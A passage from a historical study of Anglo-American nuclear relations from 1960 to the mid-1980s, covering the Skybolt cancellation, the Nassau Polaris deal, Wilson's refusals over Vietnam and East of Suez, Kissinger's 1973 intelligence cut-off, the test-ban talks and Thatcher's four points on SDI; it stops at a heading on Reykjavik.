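In 1960, after spending about £60 million, Britain gave up its own missile, Blue Streak, largely because a Soviet attack could have destroyed its fixed launch sites. Macmillan told Kennedy that the sites would also have been near towns and attracted protesters. Eisenhower offered Macmillan Skybolt on generous terms. The United States would develop it, and Britain would pay only to produce the missiles it ordered, according to Time's *The Scrap Over Skybolt*. Britain planned to order at least 100. In return, by Macmillan's account, Eisenhower wanted the submarine base at Holy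 Loch. Macmillan relied on what he called a "gentlemen's understanding" and had no alternative long-range missile.

The United States had several. In an early paper published by the National Security Archive, an American scientific panel estimated that a Skybolt force would probably cost at least as much per missile as Polaris or a mobile version of Minuteman, another American missile. Skybolt had also failed all five of its flight tests by December 1962. McNamara expected it to work only 20 to 30 per cent of the time. He decided to cancel it in November and explained the decision to Thorneycroft in London on 11 December.

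Many in Macmillan's party thought the cancellation was a plot to end the British deterrent. Holt finds that McNamara and the State Department's "Europeanists", officials who wanted Britain inside a united Western Europe, welcomed it as a way to get Britain out of the nuclear business. *The Skybolt Missile Cancellation*, a thesis from 1995, sets the charge of a plot against the American reply that the reasons were purely technical and financial. Those reasons were enough by themselves. McNamara told Macmillan that the United States would have considered continuing with Skybolt if it had no alternative. The politics mattered more afterwards, because the same State Department officials opposed giving Britain a replacement.

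### What Neustadt found

In March 1963 Kennedy asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt to find out why cancelling the Skybolt missile had caused such a quarrel with Britain. *Report to the President* (Neustadt, 1963), delivered on 15 November and then classified for thirty years, traced the crisis to a massive misunderstanding between two governments that believed they knew each other well.

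McNamara had warned the British early in November that Skybolt was in danger, and he expected them to decide what they wanted instead and ask for it. The British thought that the Americans, having promised Skybolt, should make a new offer. Each side waited for the other for about a month. Both also had political reasons to keep quiet. Macmillan's ministers could not ask for Polaris without admitting that Skybolt, the basis of their defence policy, was finished. McNamara could not easily offer Polaris while the State Department objected. When McNamara reached London, Thorneycroft was hoping for Polaris, but McNamara talked at length about why Skybolt had failed.

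The record of the Nassau talks in *Foreign Relations of the United States* supports Neustadt's account. Macmillan told Kennedy he had often heard doubts about Skybolt but had taken them for rumours spread by rival firms or services. Kennedy admitted he had not realised how strongly the British would react. He also complained that British staff at the Skybolt factory in California seemed to be saying the trouble was political rather than technical.

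Britain failed to prepare for the cancellation even though it had its own people in the factory and an ambassador who was a friend of the president. Access to American information gave British ministers plenty of warning, but they did not want to believe it.

### How Macmillan got Polaris

Kennedy and Macmillan met at Nassau on 18 December. Macmillan wanted Polaris, but the next day Kennedy offered to split the cost of finishing Skybolt, at about $100 million each. He argued that even Skybolt should deter Khrushchev, since twenty missiles in Cuba had had a deterrent effect on the United States. Thorneycroft replied that he could hardly defend it in Parliament when everyone knew it would be late, expensive and unreliable. Kennedy also offered Hound Dog, a different air-launched missile, but under a British bomber it would have cleared the runway by only eighteen inches.

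Kennedy thought this was too much to ask. Skybolt would have kept ageing bombers useful for a few more years, whereas Polaris would give Britain a modern force that could last well beyond 1970. He feared that France would demand the same help and that pressure for nuclear weapons would then grow in West Germany. George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted any new missiles to go into a multilateral NATO force that had crews of mixed nationality and from which no government could withdraw its share. Kennedy suggested that the two governments study the question over the winter.

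Macmillan needed an answer that week. He reminded Kennedy of Britain's part in inventing the bomb and of Eisenhower's promise. He said that switching from Skybolt to Polaris just meant changing a lame horse for one that could run, and Kennedy answered that these were two different races. Macmillan then said that Britain might build its own missile submarines, raise taxes and cut its forces elsewhere, which would cause a deep rift with Washington. Or he might resign and leave the Americans with a series of leaders like Hugh Gaitskell, the head of the Labour Party. Another record in *Foreign Relations of the United States* shows that on 20 December he conceded that "the whole thing is ridiculous", since British missiles would add little to Western strength. But he insisted that Britain would not be "a clown, or a satellite". He said that without a force it could use alone, Britain would have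 to make "an agonizing reappraisal" of its military and political policies.

These threats were weaker than they sounded. Macmillan had promised to do nothing petty and said that the Americans could stay at Holy Loch, so he gave up the one thing he could have withheld immediately. He had done much the same over Christmas Island. Britain also could not easily have built its own missiles. When senior ministers considered an all-British deterrent shortly after Nassau, the Foreign Office dismissed it because of the expense and Britain's lack of expertise, according to The Independent. Gaitskell's party opposed an independent deterrent, so McNamara might have found him easier to deal with on this subject.

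Macmillan's political weakness was more persuasive. If he went home with nothing, his government might fall, and many British voters would blame the United States for breaking its word. Kennedy wanted to keep him as an ally and to answer the charge of bad faith. On 21 December he agreed to sell Polaris. The *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Prime Minister Macmillan* (The American Presidency Project) also committed both governments to use their "best endeavors" to create a multilateral NATO force, though Macmillan got the exception for supreme national interests he had insisted on. His government had no enthusiasm for the multilateral force. In October 1963 Home told Kennedy that the force had "hardly a friend" in Britain, and secured a promise that the United States would proceed slowly.

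Nassau is therefore a strong case of British influence. Kennedy had arrived with other offers and his State Department advisers opposed a British Polaris force, but the records show that Macmillan changed Kennedy's mind in two days. The nuclear link also mattered, since only Britain could invoke an earlier American promise. But, as in 1958, Macmillan used the influence to obtain more access.

The danger of relying on the United States was just as real. McNamara had cancelled Skybolt because the United States no longer needed it, which left Britain without a long-term deterrent for a few weeks. Britain ended up with a better weapon, since a submarine at sea is much harder to find and destroy than a bomber on an airfield. But Kennedy agreed to provide it largely because he wanted Macmillan to stay in office, and a future prime minister could not count on such support. Within days, Macmillan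 warned Thorneycroft that Britain was still vulnerable because it did not yet have a formal agreement.

### Did Nassau cause de Gaulle's veto?

Kennedy offered France missiles on similar terms. De Gaulle rejected the offer on 14 January 1963, at the same press conference where he vetoed British entry to the EEC.

Rusk, Ball and Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, had warned that a bilateral Polaris deal would cause great difficulties in Europe. Macmillan told Kennedy that its effect on the EEC negotiations would be "absolutely none" and that French farming interests would be the cause if they failed. De Gaulle vetoed British entry less than four weeks later, which makes Macmillan's confidence look foolish. The American Conservative counts Nassau among de Gaulle's reasons, because it showed him that Britain was still an American outpost. The hasty settlement was "an excuse" for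 the veto, according to the jacket of the published edition of Neustadt's report.

Nassau was probably an excuse for de Gaulle's veto of British entry to the EEC. He had made his opposition fairly clear to Macmillan at Rambouillet on 15 and 16 December, before the Nassau talks began. He had just won a parliamentary election and could risk a quarrel with his EEC partners. French farmers also had much to gain from a common agricultural policy, which Britain, with its cheap food from the Commonwealth, might have weakened. Nassau made it easier for de Gaulle to present Britain as dependent on America, and may have affected when he acted. He is unlikely to have welcomed Britain even if Macmillan had come home without Polaris.

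Britain's nuclear ties may have done more harm by limiting what Macmillan could offer de Gaulle. He hoped to win French support for British entry to the European Economic Community by offering the prospect of nuclear cooperation. In 1962 the French asked a British firm, Foster Wheeler, for a heat exchanger and other parts for a nuclear submarine. According to Holt, Macmillan and Thorneycroft were ready to agree without asking Washington, but Home insisted on consulting the Americans, who objected. Most of the Cabinet was outraged, but the Foreign Office accepted the American decision. Its officials wrote that "the deciding factor" had to be the risk of wider damage to Anglo-American cooperation. The United States then agreed to supply France with a complete nuclear submarine, which infuriated Macmillan.

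This comes closer to subordination than anything in the test-ban talks. Macmillan wanted the sale, Washington objected, and according to the files he gave way for the sake of future cooperation. Giving way probably did not keep Britain out of the EEC, since de Gaulle was unlikely to change his view of Europe in return for a heat exchanger. But it stopped Macmillan from finding out what a larger offer might have achieved. De Gaulle's veto also took away the EEC as a hedge against American unreliability, just as Britain was about to start building submarines around an American missile.

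## 1964–1980: Vietnam, the 1973 alert and a second attempt at a test ban

Until Britain's first Polaris submarine went on patrol in 1968, the United States could have stopped missile deliveries and left Britain with expensive submarines and nothing to put in them. Its hold over British policy should therefore have been unusually strong. Yet in those years Harold Wilson, the Labour prime minister from October 1964, refused to send troops to Vietnam and announced that British forces would leave South-East Asia and the Persian Gulf. Washington objected to both decisions. They are hard to reconcile with the view that the missiles made Britain subordinate.

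### Vietnam and the price of a battalion

President Lyndon Johnson wanted British troops in Vietnam mainly to show the world that Britain was on his side, and a token force would have been enough. Wilson refused, arguing that Britain should stay out of the fighting because it had co-chaired the 1954 Geneva conference that divided Vietnam, and that its troops were busy defending Malaysia against Indonesia. As HistoryNet points out, the conflict in Malaysia ended in 1966 and Wilson still sent nobody, so he was probably more worried about opinion at home.

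Johnson's advisers considered using money to change Wilson's mind about sending troops to Vietnam. The pound was fixed at $2.80, Britain had a large trade deficit, and speculators expected a devaluation. Wilson needed American credit to avoid one. *A 'special relationship'* (Colman, 2004) describes the White House argument in the summer of 1965. McGeorge Bundy, still national security adviser, told Johnson that a British brigade in Vietnam "would be worth a billion dollars at the moment of truth for sterling". George Ball objected that the British would feel like Hessians, the German mercenaries of the American War of Independence. Johnson told Bundy to keep Vietnam and the pound separate, and Bundy reported in August that he had done so in his talks with Burke Trend, the British cabinet secretary.

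The London Review of Books' *Sterling and Strings* gofurther, arguing that the administration did use its money to press for troops. Some pressure certainly reached London. Bundy admitted once telling one of Wilson's staff that a battalion would be worth a billion, though he said he had later withdrawn the remark. In September Wilson told Ball that he would not accept a demand for troops in return for support for the pound, and he still got the support.

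Wilson did back the war in public, which was useful to Johnson because the support came from a party of the left. In March, Bundy (1965) warned the president in *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* that the British thought their position untenable without "some slight help from us". By June he was telling Johnson that British support had required little more than keeping Wilson well informed. That month Wilson proposed that four Commonwealth prime ministers tour the capitals concerned to look for a peace settlement. He assured the American ambassador, David Bruce, that he would not be party to any arrangement that Washington disliked. McNamara expected the mission to achieve nothing but thought it would help Johnson look peaceable. It failed, partly because the communist governments saw Wilson as Johnson's errand boy.

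Edward Short, Wilson's chief whip, later said that reliance on American support for sterling had forced ministers to avoid open criticism of the war. If he was right, this was a form of subordination, but it was caused by the pound rather than the nuclear partnership. Wilson always denied any such bargain, and in June 1966 he publicly dissociated Britain from the American bombing of oil depots near Hanoi and Haiphong.

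In the 1965 discussions that Colman describes, Johnson's advisers weighed loans, troops and bases against each other, but nobody proposed withholding Polaris. However, according to an American paper published by the National Security Archive, the United States decided that year to begin gradually narrowing its nuclear exchanges with Britain, after sharing virtually all its weapons technology for nearly a decade. The timing alone doesn't show that Vietnam was the reason. In 1968 the State Department still thought that the two governments worked most closely on nuclear weapons and intelligence.

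### East of Suez and the pound

Britain still kept large forces "east of Suez", chiefly in Singapore, Malaysia and the Persian Gulf. McNamara thought that the United States had the military strength to police the Indian Ocean alone, but not the political strength. His colleagues therefore made their help for sterling conditional on Britain's overseas commitments. On 9 September 1965 Ball told Wilson that the American effort to support the pound was "inextricably related" to those commitments. Wilson accepted that the two had to be considered together, and foreign central banks supplied credits of about $1 billion.

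Historians disagree about how far this bargain changed British policy. Clive Ponting thinks a series of "understandings" shaped British economic and defence policy for three years. C. J. Bartlett replies that Washington was in effect paying Wilson to do what he already wanted. Bartlett's view fits the dates better. In May 1965, before the arguments over a deal, Wilson told the Americans he would rather take half his troops out of Germany than withdraw from the Far East. The bargain may still have affected Cabinet debates, because it gave Wilson an argument against ministers who wanted to withdraw. One of them, George Brown, complained that Wilson was "bound personally and irrevocably to President Johnson".

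By 1967 Wilson could no longer afford the bases. That spring Rusk, in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to Foreign Secretary Brown*, asked the British not to adopt plans to withdraw by the mid-1970s, or at least not to announce them. Brown replied that some of the reactions to the plans seemed "somewhat exaggerated", and the government announced the plans in July.

In November, with the pound in trouble again, Wilson tried to use the bargain as leverage. He planned to warn Johnson in person that without another rescue Britain would pull its troops out of Germany and the Far East at once. To avoid alarming the markets, he gave Vietnam as the reason for the meeting, but Johnson, who disliked foreign politicians using the White House for domestic political purposes, refused to see him. A Treasury official took the threat to Washington instead. It had little effect because Britain had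 already said it was leaving Asia and the Americans now thought they could cope with a devaluation. Wilson devalued the pound to $2.40 on 18 November.

Two months later the Cabinet decided to leave both South-East Asia and the Gulf by March 1971. Brown told Rusk on 11 January 1968. According to the American record in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, Rusk said he had a reputation for being soft-spoken and asked Brown to "add several decibels" when he reported back. His advice to the Cabinet was "be Britain". In *Message From President Johnson to Prime Minister Wilson*, Johnson pleaded for at least a delay. Nicholas Katzenbach, Rusk's deputy, had recommended sending the message although he did not think it would do any good.

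Johnson wrote again on 15 January about the fifty F-111s Britain had ordered from the United States. He warned that if Wilson cancelled them, Americans would see a British isolation that would be "fatal to the chances of cooperation" in defence. This was about as close as Johnson came to threatening the whole military relationship. Wilson still cancelled the aircraft. His one concession was to delay the withdrawal by nine months, to the end of 1971.

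Britain lost some consultation as a result. Sir Patrick Dean, now ambassador in Washington, expected the Americans to make their own plans "without consulting or considering us", but he found they had no wish to retaliate just to show their resentment. Johnson told a British journalist that when common interests shrink, "the flow of communications and common business shrinks, too". He seems to have valued Britain's advice on Asia because Britain had forces there, and the nuclear exchanges could not make up for the forces' withdrawal.

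American support for the pound gave Washington more leverage over Britain than the supply of missiles did, at least until the devaluation, because withdrawing it would have done damage much faster. Britain lost $180 million of its reserves on 5 August 1965, and Bundy thought that at this rate it would have to devalue within days. A halt in missile supplies would have taken years to disarm a submarine. American officials also stated their conditions for supporting the pound, and Wilson acknowledged them. But Washington could not use this leverage freely, since a collapse of the pound would have endangered the dollar, and some Foreign Office officials suspected that the threat contained "an element of bluff". Once Wilson devalued, the Americans had much less to offer him.

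### Brimelow's draft

Under Edward Heath, the Conservative who succeeded Wilson in 1970, the Americans asked Britain for help with a matter much closer to the nuclear partnership. The Soviet Union had proposed that it and the United States renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter the larger Soviet armies in Europe, so a simple promise like this would have removed much of its protection. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wanted to keep the Soviet leaders negotiating without making that promise.

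Nixon and Kissinger secretly sought British views on the Soviet proposal (Burr 2021, *Concern About Future U.S. Reliability Influenced British Quest for Trident Missiles*). Sir Thomas Brimelow, a Foreign Office specialist on the Soviet Union, did much of the work, under the code name Hullabaloo. According to a press report on the declassified files, reposted by webofevil in *Soviets befuddled by British civil service*, he redrafted a bold Soviet text until it was mostly Whitehall jargon. Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War on 22 June 1973. It committed the two countries to avoid situations that could lead to nuclear war and to consult urgently if war threatened, but left their obligations to their allies intact.

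Brimelow had unusual access, since few governments get to write parts of an agreement between two others. But he was mostly helping Kissinger get the harmless text they both wanted. His drafting would have shown influence if Kissinger had otherwise been ready to sign something worse, but Kissinger had no wish to give up the nuclear threat that defended Western Europe. Brimelow may well have improved particular clauses, which would count as a small influence.

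The job called for knowledge of Soviet diplomacy and an ability to be vague, so the nuclear partnership was not the obvious reason for choosing Brimelow. But on the same day that he discussed the Soviet proposal in Washington, Patrick Nairne of the Ministry of Defence was there discussing how to improve Polaris. A British official forwarded both men's records of their talks with a covering note, which the National Security Archive has published.

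Kissinger thought the British owed him their support afterwards. According to a note in the Office of the Historian's *Transcript of Telephone Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant*, he told James Schlesinger, the new defence secretary, on 9 August 1973, "The Brits helped draft the nuclear agreement and now won't help defend it."

### The intelligence cut-off of August 1973

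By then Kissinger was furious with Heath over Europe. Britain had joined the European Economic Community in January. In April Kissinger announced a "Year of Europe", in which the United States and its allies would agree on a single declaration of principles covering defence, trade and money. The British suspected he meant to use the American troop presence in Europe to extract economic concessions.

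Kissinger believed that Trend had agreed to work on the declaration privately with the Americans. *A strained partnership* (Robb, 2014) finds that Kissinger had some grounds for this, but that Heath had never supported the private approach and abandoned it when the French objected. Heath told Nixon that Britain would tell the other members of the Community about its talks with the Americans, but would not tell Washington about the Community's own discussions. When Trend visited at the end of July, Kissinger told him that if Britain behaved like this, it could expect the United States to treat it like Luxembourg.

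In August Kissinger told Nixon by telephone that he was cutting Britain off from "intelligence special information". He would have the agency heads do it so that the order did not appear to come from the White House. Nixon agreed: "No special relations. Correct. They'll have the relation with the French." Air Mail's *The Real Special Relationship*, a review of Michael Smith's book on the two countries' secret services, quotes Kissinger as wanting to "shoot one across the bow".

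It is unclear how much intelligence stopped flowing. Robb treats the cut-off as real and notes that Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee met four times in August and September to discuss it. According to Middle East Eye's *British diplomats probed Kissinger on possible use of force against Saudis*, the CIA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, largely ignored the order. *A Most Divisive Year*, a thesis on the Anglo-American quarrels of 1973, concludes that cooperation between the two countries' bureaucracies "continued unabated". These accounts are compatible if Kissinger stopped some high-level material while the agencies continued routine exchanges.

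The British changed course within weeks. Heath wrote to Nixon promising close contact, dropped his plan to share full records with the Community, and had an official brief the Americans on British intentions before the European ministers met in Copenhagen. Robb regards this as a success for coercion, and he is right about the private talks. Heath had rejected an American request and then accepted it under pressure, which fits the definition of subordination better than any earlier episode. But he had wanted some kind of declaration all along, and he did not give way on the main issue. The European draft that reached Washington in September kept defence and economics separate, which Kissinger had tried to prevent.

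### Was nuclear cooperation cut too?

Robb also says that the United States suspended nuclear cooperation that summer, but his evidence shows only a delay in talks about improving Polaris. Schlesinger postponed a meeting with British officials on the excuse that he was new to his job, and he was still refusing to meet them at the end of August. He and Kissinger had arranged the delay at a time when the British badly wanted an answer. Robb's account of the summer does not show the Americans withholding Polaris parts or ending the exchanges under the 1958 agreement.

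The British also failed to get the missile technology they most wanted, a version of Poseidon (the successor to Polaris) with several separately aimed warheads. Schlesinger had advised against it before the quarrel came to a head, because it would alarm Congress and complicate arms talks with the Soviet Union, so the refusal was not only punishment. Kissinger's anger then made him less willing to reconsider. According to Burr, Kissinger also wanted to stop Western Europe from uniting against the United States, and he meant to keep the French "hoping they can get ahead of the British". He and Schlesinger discussed leading the British on as well.

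In the end, Heath chose a British design for the Polaris upgrade, which needed American help and tests in Nevada. Nixon approved that help on 17 January 1974. The day before, Britain had agreed to let the Americans expand their base on Diego Garcia, a British island in the Indian Ocean. Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy, noted that the British themselves were linking the island with the nuclear programme, as Schlesinger had wanted to do. As with Holy Loch, Britain let the Americans use its territory partly in return for nuclear access. This looks more like an exchange than subordination, since there is no sign that Heath would otherwise have refused the expansion.

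American officials kept making threats about nuclear and intelligence cooperation after Wilson returned to office in March 1974, this time to stop him from cutting defence. Robb finds that by 1976 Wilson had decided they were bluffing and largely ignored the threats. He was right that Washington did not want to end the partnership. But the cuts lowered Britain's standing as an ally, and Robb thinks this hurt James Callaghan, who succeeded Wilson that year, when another sterling crisis forced him to seek a loan from the International Monetary Fund.

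### The October war and the alert

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Heath wanted to stay neutral, largely to protect Britain's supply of Arab oil. Over the next three weeks he turned down several American requests, although he was still waiting for a decision on Polaris and had felt Kissinger's anger only two months earlier.

The Americans first asked to fly reconnaissance aircraft over the battlefield from British bases in Cyprus. Some British officials were willing to allow this if it stayed secret, but Heath suspected the pictures would go to Israel, and he refused. Kissinger, secretary of state since September, then asked Britain to propose a ceasefire at the United Nations that would send both armies back to their starting lines, and guaranteed that Egypt would accept. The British ambassador in Cairo asked President Anwar Sadat, who said he would not, and Britain declined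 to propose it. When the United States began flying weapons to Israel, it did not ask to use its own base at Mildenhall in Suffolk. Kissinger wrote that "it had been made plain that we should not ask".

The last quarrel concerned the American nuclear alert. On 24 October, when Israel was about to destroy an Egyptian army, Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. He said the Soviet Union might have to consider acting alone if the Americans would not join in. Kissinger and a small group of officials met that night and put American forces around the world, including the nuclear forces, on a heightened alert, DEFCON III.

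They consulted no ally. Kissinger told Lord Cromer, the British ambassador, about the alert and asked for Britain's "very strong support". Cromer was the only European ambassador he told what Brezhnev's letter contained. But Cromer's news reached London after the alert had become public, so Heath did not first hear of it from his own government. He ordered an inquiry into the failure and publicly criticised the alert. Even if the message had arrived promptly, Heath would have been informed but not consulted, because Macmillan's 1958 procedures did not cover an alert.

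Kissinger again ordered a temporary halt to intelligence sharing. CIA director William Colby said that the British could not "have a special relationship with us and do what they are doing". Earlier in the war, though, Kissinger had rejected using nuclear cooperation to make Britain more helpful.

The 1973 war is strong evidence against a simple version of the subordination thesis. Heath refused to let the United States use British territory during a crisis that American leaders thought might lead to a clash with the Soviet Union, and Nixon still approved the Polaris work three months later. But an Arab oil embargo could have done Britain more immediate harm than Kissinger could, and a prime minister with less at stake might have given in.

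### Ten seismic stations

The next dispute reversed the roles Britain and the United States had played in Macmillan's day. President Jimmy Carter wanted a comprehensive test ban, and in July 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating one. In a Commons statement, reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation as *House of Commons Statement*, Callaghan presented the talks as a continuation of the 1963 treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the same three countries had helped to negotiate. The new treaty would at first last three years.

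The Americans and British wanted ten seismic stations on Soviet soil to check compliance with the test ban. The Soviet Union agreed but demanded ten on British territory, including Britain's remaining colonies. The files of the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1979) describe this demand as "purely political". The Soviet negotiators had paid little attention to geography, and several of their proposed sites were in places Britain no longer ruled. They wanted "equal obligations" and were willing to consider other sites.

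Britain offered one station. Its officials thought they could probably find nine other harmless sites, but the Foreign and Commonwealth Office called them "unnecessary on technical grounds". Some places had so much background vibration that a station there would detect nothing that Soviet instruments couldn't, unless the explosion was within a few tens of kilometres. Officials also asked ministers to decide which department should pay for the stations. Another idea was to reduce the number of stations in the Soviet Union to about six, which the Foreign and Commonwealth Office considered enough for a three-year treaty. But that might have made it harder for Carter to get the treaty through the Senate.

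By April 1979 the Americans had lost patience with the British position. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, wrote to David Owen, the foreign secretary, that the talks were in "deadlock". *Foreign Relations of the United States* records that he wanted the British to know they would probably have to move more than halfway towards the Soviet position. Kingman Brewster, the American ambassador in London, advised him to wait. Britain was about to hold an election, and Brewster did not want the Conservatives to learn that Washington had apparently sided with the Soviet Union against Britain just before they took office. Vance agreed, and had Brewster deliver the message to senior civil servants instead.

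Britain therefore held out for months on a point that mattered to both superpowers. The Americans responded by writing a letter, then decided not to deliver it to its addressee. Callaghan's government was seeking more American nuclear help at the time. In January 1979 Callaghan had asked Carter whether Britain could buy Trident, and Carter had reacted favourably. Fear of losing American missiles did not make ministers give way, at least on the stations.

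### Nevada and the limits of British enthusiasm

Britain had its own reason to be wary of a ban. It no longer had a test site and exploded its devices underground in Nevada, with American permission. The upgraded Polaris warhead had needed tests there from 1974, and British scientists expected to need more for its successor. A comprehensive treaty would rule those tests out. But Britain would also have to stop if the United States gave up testing, even if it had signed nothing itself. British ministers therefore had a strong interest in the American decision, and the talks were one of the few places where they could affect it.

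The effect of this on Callaghan's government is hard to measure. *British nuclear weapons and the test ban*, which covers 1974 to 1982, lists the reliability and safety of the stockpile among Britain's concerns. Brewster nevertheless expected Labour to "move ahead" with the treaty if it won. In the Foreign Office papers, the arguments over stations are mostly about usefulness, sites and cost, and they give little support to the suspicion that Labour ministers used the stations as a pretext for blocking the ban.

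The Conservatives were more openly doubtful. Brewster predicted that their "first and preeminent concern" would be to protect Britain's future as a nuclear power. Soon after Margaret Thatcher won the election, she met Vance in London. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Secretary's Delegation in London to the Department of State*, she told him she had private scientific advice that the Soviet Union could hide explosions in salt mines, especially by timing them to coincide with predicted earthquakes. Eisenhower's advisers had worried about a similar "big hole" twenty years earlier. She also thought that the Soviet Union had used the moratorium of 1958 to prepare its next tests while the West made no progress. Vance replied that American scientists disagreed with hers, that a three-year pause would not harm the stockpile, and that the United States would stay ready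 to resume testing. He offered to send Frank Press, Carter's science adviser, to talk to her experts, which pleased her.

The talks produced no treaty. Thatcher took office in May 1979 and Ronald Reagan in January 1981, so the Acronym Institute has the dates wrong when it says that the talks foundered in 1980 as the two took power. Carter had already given a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles priority over the test ban. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 then ended that treaty's chances in the Senate, where a test ban would have been even harder to pass. Britain helped to slow the negotiations, but the United States and the Soviet Union would probably have failed to finish them anyway. There is no good evidence that British objections changed the American position.

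### France and West Germany

France and West Germany received less information from Washington than Britain did. From the late 1960s, West Germany had an understanding with Washington about consultation on the use of nuclear weapons, but the National Security Archive describes it as less comprehensive than Britain's. Neither country took part in the test-ban talks, and Kissinger did not tell either of them about Brezhnev's letter when he told Cromer.

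France and West Germany had less access than Britain, but it is much less clear that they had less influence. Neither sent troops to Vietnam. In 1973 the French foreign minister publicly rejected Kissinger's plan for the declaration, and Kissinger told his staff, "We hit the British, ignore the French". He also threatened France's economy and the continued presence of the American garrison in West Germany, so allies without Britain's access came under pressure too. But he could punish Britain by withholding intelligence and postponing a meeting about Polaris. He had no such favours to withdraw from France, which he was trying to tempt with nuclear help.

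West Germany had an advantage because Washington sometimes needed its consent. In 1979 Carter was ready to sell Britain Trident, but he asked Thatcher to delay her request until NATO had agreed to station new American missiles in Europe. He feared that the sale would give other allies an excuse to refuse the missiles. Britain was asking for a favour, so it had to wait while Washington sought those allies' consent.

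## 1981–1996: Thatcher's appeals to Reagan and the end of British testing

Thatcher got Trident after NATO had agreed to take the new American missiles, and from January 1981 she also had a friend in the White House, Ronald Reagan, who shared her views on the Soviet Union and listened to her. The best-known claims that a British leader changed American nuclear policy concern their eight years in office together. It is hard to tell whether the nuclear partnership gave her that influence, because Reagan might have given way to a friend whether or not her country bought American missiles. The end of British nuclear testing, which came after both had left office, is better evidence of what the partnership could achieve without the friendship.

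### The Falklands, Grenada and Libya

When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Reagan's government tried to mediate and sided with Britain only at the end of the month. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, began supplying Britain with fuel, ammunition and Sidewinder air-to-air missiles without waiting for that decision, and American agencies shared intelligence. On 31 May Reagan telephoned Thatcher to suggest a settlement before her troops completed their victory, and she refused. He had agreed to sell her the latest version of Trident only weeks before the invasion, but neither of them seems to have raised the sale during the dispute. Weinberger's sympathy for Britain and the two countries' ordinary military and intelligence ties are enough to explain the help.

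The next year, Reagan invaded Grenada despite Thatcher's objections. Grenada was a Caribbean member of the Commonwealth with the Queen as its head of state, and a faction of its Marxist government had killed the prime minister. Reagan told Thatcher that he was considering an invasion the evening before American troops landed on 25 October 1983. She could have refused to accept the first American cruise missiles, which he was about to send to Greenham Common in Berkshire, but she let them come.

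In April 1986 Reagan asked Thatcher to let American bombers based in England attack Libya, which he blamed for bombing a Berlin nightclub used by American soldiers. Thatcher questioned the targets and the legal grounds, then agreed. France refused to let the aircraft fly over its territory. Reagan had to ask Thatcher because the bombers were on British soil, and she owed him for his support in the Falklands War. That summer he persuaded the Senate to approve a treaty that made it easier to extradite IRA suspects to Britain, partly as thanks. The bases and gratitude are enough to explain both favours, without the nuclear partnership.

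### Four points on missile defence

In March 1983 Reagan called for research into weapons that could shoot down Soviet missiles in flight. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Thatcher supported the research, partly because the Soviet Union was doing its own. But she believed that the threat of nuclear retaliation had kept the peace in Europe for forty years, and Reagan was describing SDI as a way to escape that threat. Britain also worried that a similar Soviet defence might stop the few missiles Britain could fire, even if it could not stop the much larger American force. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited such defences, which suited Britain, but only the superpowers had signed it.

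Thatcher took these worries to Reagan at Camp David, the president's country retreat, on 22 December 1984. A few days earlier she had met Mikhail Gorbachev, a rising member of the Soviet leadership, who asked her to tell "your friend President Reagan" not to go ahead. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Thatcher-Reagan meeting at Camp David* (1984), the American record of the talks, she assured Reagan that she had backed SDI research and had refused to let Gorbachev divide them.

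Thatcher then said in front of Reagan's advisers that a missile defence that worked 95 per cent of the time would still leave more than 60 million people dead, and that she was "not convinced of the need to deploy such a system". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, replied that she was assuming existing deterrence could last, when new mobile Soviet missiles might make it unstable. The British record, the National Security Archive's *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984), confirms that her main objection was that an enemy could too easily neutralise or overwhelm the system.

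In her own account, which the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published, she jotted down four points while talking to McFarlane, and her officials filled in the details. The two staffs settled the text over lunch, Reagan approved it, and she announced it to the press:

1. The Western aim was to keep a military balance, taking account of Soviet developments, and not to achieve superiority.
2. Because of treaty obligations, any deployment of SDI would have to be a matter for negotiation.
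3. The overall aim was to strengthen deterrence and not to undermine it.
4. East–West negotiations should aim for security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides.

Reagan had already made most of these points to Thatcher that morning, when he told her that SDI was strictly meant to strengthen deterrence, that he wanted to reduce nuclear weapons and that the United States was not seeking superiority. The second point went furthest beyond what he had said. Before lunch he had said only that he would deal with production and deployment at the appropriate time, but he now accepted in public that he would have to negotiate first. The four points also left out his hope of eliminating nuclear weapons, which he had raised repeatedly at the meeting.

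Some of Reagan's officials welcomed the result. In a memoir excerpt on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's site, an American, apparently Secretary of State George Shultz, called it "an excellent statement" and praised the way it set research apart. Charles Powell, Thatcher's private secretary, wanted that distinction made explicit. He wrote by hand on the foundation's *Camp David Declaration (draft)* (1984) that SDI "at present is solely a research programme".

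It is much harder to find an American decision that the four points changed. Reagan reaffirmed them in February 1985, and the next month Thatcher cited them in the Commons as the agreed position (Hansard, 1985). In January 1987 Weinberger backed deploying SDI in stages. When a Labour MP asked what this meant for the agreement, Thatcher replied only that she had no plans to review it (Hansard, 1987). SDI never reached deployment, so nobody found out whether Washington would have negotiated first. In 1996 a peer asked whether the Americans had dropped the four points. Baroness Chalker, a Foreign Office minister, answered that they had related to the "then" programme (Hansard, 1996).

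Thatcher influenced what Reagan said he would do, at a time when he had nothing to deploy. Britain's nuclear status may have helped her get a hearing on deterrence, but in the American record she relies on argument and on Reagan's wish not to seem at odds with a close supporter. He told her he hoped the points would quell reports that they disagreed.

### Reykjavik

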